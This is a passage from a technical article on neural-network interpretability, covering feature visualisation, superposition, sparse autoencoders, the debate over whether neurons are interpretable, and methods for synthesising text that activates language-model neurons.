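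In all three networks, the features progressed from colours and lines in the early layers to objects in the late ones. In the network trained with labels, the early features depended heavily on the patch grid. One responded to L-shaped corners only when a corner fitted inside a single patch. The second layer had curve detectors that together covered every angle the team drew, as in GoogLeNet. By layer 5, one feature responded to the foreheads of many animals. Features in the middle layers were harder to interpret than early or late ones, partly because some represented things like a vanishing point or the gap between two objects.

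Class labels shape these features gradually. For *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026), Järve, Khajuria and colleagues trained a small transformer on ImageNet for 300 passes through the data and extracted sparse features from the CLS token during training. They counted a feature as class-specific if its normalised activation for one class was more than twice that for any other. The share of class-specific features rose from 8% (70 of the 825 analysed) after the first pass to 33% (461 of 1,406) at the end. Features that moved between layers during training usually became easier to detect in an earlier layer, and deep layers settled sooner than shallow ones.

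### Networks trained without labels

The DINO networks have no output for "dog" or "dumbbell", so there is no class score to maximise. Their inner features still become more complex with depth, as the annotations of DINOv2 show. This progression therefore does not require class labels.

Networks differ in some of the features they learn. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds features that several networks share and optimises a separate image of each feature for each network, so the versions can be compared. DINOv2 responded more strongly than the others to curves, especially large ones. It also had its own features for converging perspective lines and scenes viewed at an angle. Some optimised images revealed more than the photographs did. For example, one shared feature responded to brown grass in photographs, but for some networks the optimised image also contained birds.

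Networks can produce patterns that are absent from their input, which raises a difficulty for images grown from noise. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) fed white noise to DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3 and examined the keys in the last layer. The pixel values were independent of one another, so any pattern spanning several patches had to come from the network. The keys showed a faint top-to-bottom gradient in the base-size DINO, patterns aligned with the grid in DINOv2, and smooth waves in DINOv3.

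To measure how much of the response was the same for every noise image, they used eight images and compared the average response R̄₁ to four of them with the average R̄₂ to the other four:

κ = (R̄₁ · R̄₂) / (mean of ‖Rᵢ‖² over all eight)

Suppose each response is a fixed pattern plus a part that changes with the noise. The changing parts largely cancel in the dot product, so κ is roughly the fixed pattern's share of the total squared length. If the fixed pattern has a squared length of 3 and the changing part has 1, κ is about 0.75. Lin and colleagues found that κ was low for DINO's last layer and high for its successors.

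The fixed patterns also affect how the networks handle photographs. In the base-size DINOv3, the 2% of directions in the last layer's keys that carry the pattern accounted for 65% of the variation between patches. Methods that find objects by grouping similar patches therefore grouped them partly by the pattern. On one test set, scaling those directions down let such a method locate an object in 68.1% of photographs, up from 42.5%.

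Lin and colleagues traced the cause to the training tasks. DINO learns only to give similar overall outputs for different crops of a picture. Its successors also learn to predict the features of hidden patches from the visible ones, which rewards strong priors about what a patch contains. In otherwise identical training runs, the pattern stayed strong up to the last layer only when this second task was included.

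DeepDream's squared objective gives more weight to strongly active neurons. If it were applied to these keys and the picture started as noise, it would probably amplify the fixed pattern from the first step. The resulting waves would reflect a real property of the network, but they would not represent an object or texture that the layer detects.

### What a layer holds beyond what excites it

An optimised image shows one input that produces a strong response. It does not show how later layers use that response, which can even be the reverse of what the image suggests. GoogLeNet's 3a has a channel that detects black-and-white pictures, and almost all its large weights are negative. In simplified form, with three colour channels from the layer below, it computes

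a = max(0, 5 − c₁ − c₂ − c₃)

A grey patch gives 5, and a patch that raises any colour channel to 6 gives 0. The optimised images for c₁, c₂ and c₃ would show bright colours, but this channel uses those three channels to detect that colour is missing.

Some annotated transformer features respond to a fixed position, such as one row of patches, almost regardless of what the picture contains. Changing the pixels hardly changes their response, so gradient ascent has little gradient to follow. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), which sorted DINO's activations into 32,000 features, found that classification relies on "Elsewhere" detectors, which respond away from an object and work as a kind of learned negation. An image that excites such a detector need not contain the object that the detector helps to identify. Finding the outlines of objects relied on boundary features, and estimating depth relied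 on three families of visual cues.

A layer can also contain information that no single unit displays. *DINOv3* (2025) tested how well each layer of a network with 7 billion weights supports different tasks. Classification improved steadily with depth, but estimating distance, tracking objects and matching points between views of a scene worked best around layer 32 and slightly less well at the end. The later layers lose some geometric information, and a sequence of images that runs from edges to objects does not show this loss.

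A pattern that excites a unit does not necessarily matter for ordinary photographs. The work on MACO found that optimised class images for vision transformers contain unusually strong high frequencies. But when Ghiasi and colleagues removed high frequencies from photographs, transformers lost less accuracy than ResNets did.

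## Neurons, directions and sparse features

Gradient ascent produces one image, but a unit may respond to several kinds. In GoogLeNet, the varied images for channel 143 of layer 4a have fur in common, though the channel at first looked like a dog-head detector. The images for channel 55 of layer 4e show cats, foxes and cars, which have no such obvious link. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. If many units are polysemantic, making more images of each one may not be enough, and single channels may be the wrong things to visualise.

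### Optimising several images together

To get varied images, the program optimises several at once and maximises

Σ a(xₖ) + λD

where a(xₖ) is the unit's activation for image k, and D is the diversity term, minus the sum of the cosines between the images' Gram matrices. The weight λ sets how much variety counts against activation. Because Gram matrices ignore position, the program gains nothing by moving the same dog's head to another corner.

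Suppose a unit's activation is 10 for a cat and 8 for a car, and the program optimises two images:

| Pair of images | Total activation | Cosine | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 3 | Score, λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar cats | 20 | 1 | 20 | 17 | 14 |
| A cat, and a cat with extra eyes | 19.5 | 0.5 | 19.5 | 18 | 16.5 |
| A cat and a car | 18 | 0.2 | 18 | 17.4 | 16.8 |

Without the diversity term, the program produces two cats. With a moderate weight on the term, it adds eyes unrelated to the unit, because they make the images different with little loss elsewhere in the objective. The car appears only with a larger weight. *Feature Visualization* warns of such unrelated details and also of images that differ in unnatural ways. For the channel that responds to balls, ideally one image would show a football and another a golf ball, but the term does not favour that division. Sorting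 photographs into groups gives more natural divisions, though it may be less helpful for predicting how the network behaves on other data.

### Neurons as axes

A layer with 512 channels outputs 512 numbers at each position. One can treat these numbers as a point in a 512-dimensional space, in which each neuron is an axis. Gradient ascent works along any direction in this space, not only along an axis. In *Feature Visualization*, for instance, adding a channel for black-and-white pictures to one for mosaics produced a black-and-white mosaic.

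Earlier studies disagreed about whether the axes are special. According to the same article, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that random directions seemed just as meaningful as the axes, but Bau, Zhou and colleagues later found that the axes were interpretable more often. The article also reports, from experience, that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do. Its published examples were chosen by hand, so they don't show how often random directions seem interpretable.

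One reason to expect the neurons' axes to matter is that the network replaces negative sums with zero for each neuron separately. For example, weighted sums of (3, −1) become (3, 0). If the same step worked along axes turned counterclockwise by 45 degrees, the result would be (1, 1). Training can therefore treat the neurons' own axes differently from other directions.

Images optimised for random directions may look meaningful because each direction gives a few neurons large weights. Layer 4d has 528 channels, and 528 weights drawn from a standard normal distribution will include about a dozen above 2. Gradient ascent can then produce a high activation along the direction by exciting a few of the neurons with the largest weights, and the image will show what those neurons respond to. A readable image along a random direction is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that direction.

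### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition. On this account, a network needs more features than it has neurons, so it gives each feature a direction of its own and lets the directions overlap. Here is how three features could share two neurons, using the values before the network replaces negative ones with zero:

| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
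|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Car front | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Building | −1 | 0 |

The first neuron is polysemantic, because cats and cars raise it equally. An image that maximises it could show either, or a mixture.

A later layer can still tell the features apart. To detect cats, it multiplies the two values by 0.5 and 0.87 and adds the products. A cat gives 1, while a car or a building gives −0.5, which becomes zero. But if a cat and a car occur at the same position, the two values are 1 and 0, and the detectors for cats and cars both give only 0.5. The arrangement works well only if the features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

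Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, write the activations h of a layer with d neurons as

h = Σ vₖwₖ, summed over k = 1 to m, with m > d

where vₖ is the strength of feature k and wₖ its direction. Ideally, each direction would have a dot product of 1 with itself and 0 with every other. For unrelated features, the squared deviations from this ideal must add up to at least m − d. In the example the minimum is 1, and the actual total is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. Park and colleagues state a similar limit for related features, but it can't hold in general, since features with the same meaning could share one direction without any error.

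The best-known case, a neuron for cat faces and car fronts in the image network GoogLeNet, also influenced work on language models. Anthropic (2023) used it as the first example when arguing that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features lie along unknown directions, a researcher needs a way to find them. A sparse autoencoder learns them from the layer's activations. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, use essentially this form:

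1. Run many pictures through the network and store the activations h at the chosen layer.
2. Encode each h as z = max(0, Wₑ(h − b)). Each row of the matrix Wₑ belongs to one feature, and there are usually many more features than neurons.
3. Decode the result as ĥ = W_d z + b. Column k of W_d is the direction wₖ that feature k adds back.
4. Adjust the matrices and b to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zₖ.

The squared error rewards an accurate copy, and the penalty keeps most features at zero. The network itself does not change.

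In the example with two neurons, a cat of strength 2 gives h = (1, 1.73). Without a penalty, an autoencoder that had found the three directions could encode this as 2 for the cat feature and zero for the others, and decode it exactly. The penalty would lower the encoded strength, z, slightly. With λ = 0.4, the quantity to minimise is (2 − z)² + 0.4z, which is lowest at z = 1.8. The autoencoders in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the largest features and setting the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty.

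### Gradient ascent on a sparse feature

To visualise feature k, the program attaches the encoder to the network, keeps the weights of both fixed and maximises zₖ. While the feature is active, the gradient is

∂zₖ/∂x = Σ eᵢ · ∂aᵢ/∂x

where eᵢ is the encoder's weight from neuron i to feature k. This is the same as ascent along a direction, except that the autoencoder has learned the weights. Ascent on the cat feature uses the weights (0.5, 0.87), so it raises the second neuron too, which a car would lower. Ascent on the first neuron alone could not separate them. If the feature starts at zero, its gradient is zero as well, so the program has to use the value from before the threshold, as it does for an inactive channel.

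*SALVE* started from noise and repeatedly changed the image to activate one feature more strongly. Circular shapes appeared first, then an object with the texture of a golf ball. The features came from the last layer before the class scores in a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on ten categories. A single feature dominated each category, so the golf ball resembles an ordinary class image. A feature shared by churches and tower-like petrol pumps is more informative about the network. Weakening the connections that depend on it lowered accuracy for petrol pumps but hardly affected accuracy for churches, probably because churches have other distinctive features such as steeples.

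### What autoencoders have found in image networks

The ten curve channels in GoogLeNet's layer 3b cover most angles but leave gaps. In 2024, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and found more curve detectors that filled gaps. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. The researchers tested the curve features with drawn curves and visualised them using the 2017 recipe. While checking their copy of GoogLeNet, they found that converting it to a newer programming library had altered a normalisation step and significantly changed the network's behaviour. Images made with the uncorrected copy may therefore reflect a slightly different network.

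The extra curve detectors are consistent with the superposition account but don't prove it. A curve whose orientation falls between those of two detectors partly activates both. An autoencoder with spare capacity could learn a separate feature for that combination, even if the network doesn't use the combination separately.

Evidence from vision transformers covers more features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports ratings of 640 randomly selected neurons and features per layer by the researchers, who did not know which were which, and ratings by 16 people from outside the field. Both groups saw photographs instead of optimised images, and both found the features more interpretable than the neurons in every layer.

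The same team kept only a limited number of units in each layer, replaced the others with their median values, and measured how much of the class score remained. On average across different limits, features preserved 94% of the score in the network trained with labels, 85% in DINOv2 and 82% in CLIP, while neurons preserved 61%, 43% and 32%. The features therefore capture more of what the networks compute, and are also easier for people to describe.

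Cleaner features can come at a cost, which Park and colleagues measured on a convolutional network trained on over 100,000 microscope images of nerve cells. The cells came from healthy people and from patients with Parkinson's disease. Individual channels often responded to two parts of the cell, such as mitochondria and lysosomes, while many sparse features responded to one. Optimised images of the features showed recognisable structures, including mitochondria and lysosomes clustered around the nucleus. These are the results for autoencoders with 4,096 features:

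| Penalty λ | Features active at once | Variation not reproduced | Average overlap between features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13.2 | 24% | 0.099 |
| 800 | 7.6 | 40% | 0.082 |
| 3,200 | 2.9 | 72% | 0.052 |

For their interpretations, Park and colleagues used the autoencoder trained with the largest penalty, so the images come from a model that fails to reproduce 72% of the variation in the layer's activations. Its features still predicted the cell type with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for the original activations. The features therefore retain most of the information needed for that task but miss much of what the layer represents.

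An autoencoder can also find plausible features in a network that has learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare such results to a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics detected a dead salmon's response to social scenes. They recommend testing each explanation against a specific alternative. For sparse features, an obvious comparison is an autoencoder trained on a copy of the network whose weights are random.

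### The location of a feature and its cause

Photographs can give a wrong idea of what a sparse feature responds to, as they can with channels. In CLIP, Han and colleagues found a feature they named "Despair" whose highest activation was on a patch of floor in the background. Attribution showed that spilled pills were driving the response, and the feature fired only when a frowning face was also present. Attention had carried the information to the floor patch. Han and colleagues examined the first 100 features of each layer by hand and found that about 14% of those in layer 22 were active away from their cause, while such features were rare before layer 9.

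Gradient ascent has an advantage here because back-propagation runs through the attention steps. The program therefore changes the pixels that affect the feature, even if the feature is active elsewhere in the image, such as on a patch of floor.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, address another ambiguity. Two features may be active on the same bird and the same feathers although one represents a pattern and the other its density. Their program changes the strength of a feature in a real photograph by replacing a patch's activations h with

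h + (γ − 1)zₖwₖ

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 2 doubles it. A separate network then turns the altered activations into a picture. An AI model used such pictures, or photographs, to predict which of two new photographs would activate a feature more. Guessing would give 50%. For features of DINOv3, the results on photographs of North American birds and on ImageNet were as follows:

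| Evidence for each feature | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with high activation | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| The same, plus altered pictures | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Photographs with high and low activation | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds | 74.8% | 76.2% |

The altered pictures helped a little with birds, where details matter, but made predictions slightly worse on ImageNet. Photographs that hardly activate the feature helped much more. An image optimised only to maximise a feature lacks this contrast. The altered pictures also depend on the network that generates them, as EnergyDPS depends on its diffusion model.

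### The case for neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata had previously studied GoogLeNet's curve detectors and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The essay is a working hypothesis, and part of its evidence comes from GoogLeNet.

Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the new version. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also generally easy to interpret. Neurons in a smaller network covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. Superposition would predict that a smaller network packs more unrelated things into each neuron.

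The essay also reinterprets the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, in which GoogLeNet seemed to spread a car feature across several dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata, who helped discover the circuit, now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published example of this kind.

According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and cars have in common. If so, channel 55 would be much like channel 143, where viewers had also missed a shared element. Drawn V shapes would be a good test of this, as drawn curves were for the curve detectors.

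The article also reports objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work.

Cammarata's other evidence comes from language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which can be positive or negative. Cammarata cautions that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing, and attributes most of the remaining mixtures to gradual growth during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

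In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap studied both what activates a language model's neurons and what those neurons contribute to the output. They switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promoted the word "John" in both cases.

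Other work on language models supports this view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, but Tigges and colleagues accept that some are truly polysemantic.

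The sparsity result depends on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added error to 23 open models. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the largest needed 21.5%. The largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token. Even if each neuron is readable, a researcher may have to read many of them to explain one prediction.

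### How far this applies to image networks

Cammarata's retrained network is direct evidence about image networks, and it weakens the claim that they need superposition because they have too few neurons. But its weights differ from those of the GoogLeNet behind DeepDream and most published feature visualisations, so its readable neurons don't show that GoogLeNet's are readable. Retraining with the original architecture still gave messy deep layers. Cammarata followed some of the least readable neurons during training and found that they had come to respond to neighbouring subjects as well. Someone who maximises such a neuron may still get a picture of only one of its subjects.

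The language-model results are harder to transfer to GoogLeNet. Its channels output only zero or positive numbers, so they have no negative pole. Shone and Dunlap could also interpret a neuron's output through the words it promotes, but a channel in the middle of GoogLeNet passes its output to channels in later layers.

A neuron with a single, clear output can still have several unrelated triggers. If one could run gradient ascent on the "John" neuron, it might find references to the password cracker and miss references to the Gospel. Because feature visualisation searches for inputs, it still needs varied images when a neuron's output is coherent.

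Tigges and colleagues report that the more strongly a neuron activated, the more the model depended on it and the more precisely they could describe it. If this held for images, it would favour activation maximisation, because an image that maximises a neuron would show its most important role. However, the frequent weak activations of GoogLeNet's curve detectors account for a substantial share of their total output, which is a reason for some caution.

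The results for vision transformers also conflict less than they seem to, because researchers use "neuron" for different things. The language-model studies examine the expanded layer inside each feed-forward block. Ghiasi and colleagues obtained readable images for the corresponding layer in ViT-B/16, which has 3,072 values. The comparison that favoured sparse features used autoencoders trained on the 768 values passed from block to block, and its "neurons" appear to be individual values from that smaller set. A more direct test would compare the 3,072 values with sparse features trained on the same layer, using both photographs and optimised images.

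## Language models, whose inputs cannot be changed gradually

Gradient ascent on the "John" neuron would run into a problem because words, unlike the brightness of pixels, can't be changed gradually. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each one with a fixed list of numbers called its embedding. Gradient ascent can change these numbers slightly, but the new list is almost never the embedding of another token, so it no longer corresponds to any text.

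### Vectors between words

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, each with an embedding of two numbers, and a unit has the activation

a = max(0, 10 − (e₁ − 1)² − 9(e₂ − 1)²)

The maximum is 10, at (1, 1), which lies between the three tokens:

| Token | Embedding | Activation | Distance from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | (1, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| river | (3, 1) | 6 | 2 |
| seven | (−1, 0) | 0 | 2.2 |

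If ascent starts from "river", the gradient is (−4, 0). One step of 0.1 moves the vector to (2.6, 1), which does not match any token, and further steps bring it close to (1, 1). The vector's activation rises at every step, but the nearest token is now "lamp", whose activation of 1 is much lower than that of "river", the best token.

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, measured this effect in BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. For each of 924 neurons, they optimised an unrestricted input in place of a single word, and tried every word in the vocabulary. The average activation was 42.5 for the optimised inputs and 1.3 for the best real words. The optimised inputs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.12 to the nearest word. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67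 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". The nearest word was the most activating word for only 0.3% of the neurons.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons in BERT do not encode words, but they acknowledge that ascent without a regulariser may instead have found the textual equivalent of the noise in images. BERT never receives such vectors in normal use, so a high response to them is weak evidence of how it handles text.

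Optimising the input for groups of neurons gave better results. For each of 100 words, the researchers selected the neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's maximum over the vocabulary, and raised their average activation. With 250 neurons, the nearest word to the optimised input was the original word in 67% of cases, but with 10 neurons it never was. Since the original word determined which neurons were used, the experiment is closer to feature inversion than to finding out what an unknown unit responds to.

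### Mixtures of tokens

One workaround is to optimise a probability for each token instead of the embedding. The model then receives a weighted average of embeddings,

e = Σ pᵥeᵥ, summed over all tokens v

where the probabilities pᵥ are positive and add up to one. This alone does not solve the problem. In the example, a mixture of one third of each token gives exactly (1, 1), so the best mixture is still not a word.

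Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, therefore used the Gumbel-softmax trick, which gradually forces the mixture towards a single token:

p = softmax((log q + g) / τ)

Here q contains the current probabilities, g is random noise, and τ is a temperature that the program slowly lowers. If q is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the noise is zero, a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a temperature of 0.1 raises the first token's probability to 99.4%. When the noise is included, each token's chance of coming out highest equals its probability in q.

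They tested this on a small model trained on 566,435 photograph captions. One half of the model predicted the next word, and the other predicted visual features of the photograph. This was the only gradient method they compared that found word sequences that activated units more strongly than the best ones in a corpus. For the language half's "race" unit, the best corpus phrase was about horse racing. The optimised sequence included both "horseback" and "motocycles" (a misspelling in the model's vocabulary), and raised the activation from 9.5 to 13.3.

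The "race" unit is an output score for a word, much like a class logit. In the hidden layers, Poerner and colleagues optimised groups of neurons, because a single neuron's activation easily reaches its upper limit. The method also beat the corpus search in these layers.

The method worked much less well on BERT. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) started from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated a neuron most, so a search that could change any word should have reached at least as high an activation. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.044 to 0.057, but the sentence turned into gibberish. Other runs ended with a lower activation than they started with. Changing only one word worked more often, but still not reliably.

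Bäuerle and Wexler found two likely causes. In one run, "hands" was the best token for its position but had a low weight in the mixture, and the falling temperature eliminated it. That left three word fragments, none of which activated the neuron strongly. The three-token example has the same problem, because the gradient is zero at the equal mixture and so does not favour "river". In another case, the neuron responded strongly to "for" but only weakly to the tokens with the most similar embeddings, so the gradient around them would not reliably lead to "for".

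Feature inversion worked better than maximisation. Bäuerle and Wexler started from random words and tried to recover a sentence from the activations of an entire layer. They recovered more of it from early layers than from late ones. Some words, such as "duties" and "sites", turned into words with related meanings, while commas and "and" were replaced by seemingly random tokens in fairly early layers. Inversion may have worked better partly because the original sentence is a perfect solution made of real tokens, whereas the mixture that maximises an activation can be far from any word.

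### Swapping whole tokens

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, avoided mixtures altogether. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), keeps eight prompts of 12 tokens each, which start out random. It repeats these steps 300 times:

1. Use the gradient to estimate how much every possible swap of one token would improve each prompt.
2. Keep the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
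3. Make 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token replaced by a promising one.
4. Run the variants through the model and choose eight prompts for the next round.

The estimate in step 1 is the gradient multiplied by the difference between the two embeddings. It can be badly wrong because a swap changes the embedding by a large amount, and the gradient describes only small changes. In the example, the gradient at "lamp" is (0, −18), so the estimated gain is 18 for "river" and 36 for "seven", but the actual changes are +5 and −1. Step 4 corrects such errors by measuring the activation for real text.

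Prompts chosen only for activation are usually gibberish, so EPO also scores fluency, which has a role like that of the regularisers for images. It maximises

a(t) − λH(t), with H(t) = −(1/n) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. H is the cross-entropy, which is low for predictable text. Raising e to the power H gives the perplexity. In the Pile, the collection of texts used to train the model they studied, 12-token passages have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, or a perplexity of about 40.

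No single weight λ suits every unit, so each of the eight places in the population uses a different one, from 0.1 to 10. Together, the best prompts form a trade-off curve, on which the only way to gain activation is to accept less fluent text. These are four of the prompts for neuron 0 in layer 2, with an example of a weight that favours each of them over the others on the curve:

| Prompt | Activation | Perplexity | λ |
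|---|---|---|---|
| "HRC) and other discoursing members held a meeting" | −0.05 | 42 | 10 |
| "HRC) and other discoursing organizations. In Chap" | 2.54 | 79 | 3 |
| "HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In" | 4.71 | 549 | 1 |
| "OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent" | 6.71 | 156,520 | 0.1 |

The most fluent prompt doesn't activate the neuron at all, and the one that activates it most is hardly readable. The prompts in between suggest that the neuron responds to something near the end of the text, but they don't show what it is.

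### Units in Pythia-12B

Thompson and colleagues applied EPO to Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion weights. They ran it once on each of six neurons in different layers, to show results that were not hand-picked, and studied two other neurons more closely.

Neuron 5 in layer 10 had the clearest results. Over 60 runs, nearly all prompts with an activation above 5 contained a phrase related to examples, such as "for example", "i.e." or the Spanish "ejemplo". The neuron also responded to the misspelling "exmaple" and to odd combinations like "ie for example", which a corpus search would be unlikely to find. Many unrelated prompts produced activations below 5. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run could have missed the pattern.

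The role of neuron 1000 in layer 3 remained unclear. It responded to words for components, such as "modules", to list markers like "1:" and to "depending". Even the prompts that activated it most strongly had no obvious common theme.

They also optimised prompts for 50 random directions in each of seven layers. Without a limit on cross-entropy, EPO reached higher activations than the best passages in 100 million tokens of the Pile. When they counted only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the passages did slightly better, so EPO's advantage for these directions came from text unlike the training data. For the "example" neuron, however, EPO's activations at a cross-entropy of about 4 were still 1 to 1.5 higher than those from the corpus.

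### Synthesised text and corpus examples

Researchers usually interpret a unit in a language model by running a large corpus through the model and reading the passages that activate the unit most. One scan covers thousands of units, while synthesis needs a separate search for each unit. At about 80 seconds per search, a typical sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features would take 15 days on one graphics card. For only a few units, synthesis takes less computing time than scanning a corpus.

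The text examples that most strongly activate a neuron or feature depend on the corpus searched. Baeumel and colleagues cite an earlier study of BERT in which a neuron's top examples suggested one concept in one dataset and an unrelated concept in another. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, found similar problems with sparse features. One feature's top examples were mostly about recent celebrities, but synthesised prompts about famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Another feature responded mainly to the number "1", although its published description suggested something else.

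Graham and colleagues compared several methods on 102 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They also extended EPO in two ways. In one, GPT-4o periodically rewrites the prompts. In the other, a second language model fills in new text around the most activating tokens. An activation of 1 in this table equals the highest value recorded for the feature in a corpus:

| Method | Mean activation | Features on which it beat the corpus examples |
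|---|---|---|
| EPO | 3.11 | about 95% |
| EPO with rewriting | 3.56 | 95% |
| EPO with filling in | 3.79 | 97% |
| Token swaps without a fluency score | 2.11 | 69% |
| GPT-4o, given corpus examples and a description | 0.45 | 17% |

The means are unreliable. By definition, no corpus example should score above 1, but one scored 35.4, so for some features the recorded maximum must differ from what the researchers measured. The win rates do not depend on that maximum, but the comparison accepted prompts with a cross-entropy of up to 9 (a perplexity of about 8,100), so some winning prompts may be far from ordinary text.

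Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, ranked the methods differently. On 486 features of the same model, token swaps without a fluency score beat EPO 63% of the time. They ran EPO for 50 rounds instead of the original 300 and did not filter the prompts for fluency, so the ranking seems to depend on the settings. Their own method starts with prompts built from the model's likely next tokens, then alternates between swaps guided by the gradient and swaps to tokens that are likely under the model. It beat EPO on 79% of features.

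They also tested how useful the gradient is for choosing tokens. Swaps that raised the activation were spread about evenly across the gradient's ranking, although the largest gains came disproportionately from the top. The searches got stuck easily. On a set weighted towards difficult features, repeated runs from the same starting prompt typically differed by 20% of the highest corpus activation.

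Three people, including one of the researchers, rated how clearly prompts for 60 features showed each feature's pattern. A fluency penalty made no significant difference to the ratings, but prompts with higher activations tended to get better ones (a correlation of 0.65). In images, ascent without a regulariser produces noise. Restricting prompts to real tokens may already be a strong constraint, because it rules out all the vectors between words. However, the raters had seen an explanation of each feature and its top corpus examples, so their ratings don't test whether a prompt could reveal a pattern that wasn't already known.

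Another approach is to have a language model write the test texts. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 a feature's top ten corpus examples and had it propose four explanations, write texts to test them, and revise the explanations using the measured activations. One feature's published description was "English negative contractions", but the feature responded to "can't" and not at all to texts with "won't" and "don't". Maximisation alone would not have ruled out these other contractions.

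To score an explanation, the researchers tested whether new texts written from it activated the feature. In layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B, accuracy rose from 0.30 for the published explanations to 0.80 for the revised ones. In layer 11 of Qwen3-4B, it rose only from 0.12 to 0.23. The revised explanations were also somewhat better at predicting activations on existing text. These figures come from just ten features per layer.

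For features that depend on a single token, a program can test every token in the vocabulary instead of using the gradient. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an AI agent that does this by inserting tokens into short templates, such as "The" followed by the token. This quickly becomes impractical for longer patterns, since BERT's 30,522 tokens already form about 932 million ordered pairs.

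## Experiments that show the images to people and animals

Researchers can test whether optimised images show what a unit responds to by asking people who have seen the images to predict which new photographs will activate it. SAGE tests its explanations of text features in a similar way. The people who rated EnergyDPS images for clarity did not make such predictions.

### Optimised images compared with photographs

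In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the first prediction test for inner channels. They made images for GoogLeNet's channels with the method from *Feature Visualization* (2017). In each trial, one side of the screen showed nine images that strongly activated a channel, and the other side showed nine that minimised its average weighted sum. Two ImageNet photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, appeared in the middle. The participant had to pick the one with the high activation, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

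Other trials used photographs as references, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline. Ten people familiar with convolutional networks worked through 45 channels in a laboratory:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | close to 50% |
| Optimised | 82% |
| Photographs | 92% |

The optimised images clearly helped participants, but the photographs helped more. With photographs, participants also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster and were more often certain of them.

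A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, varied the number of references:

| References in each trial | Optimised | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 64% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72% | 91% |

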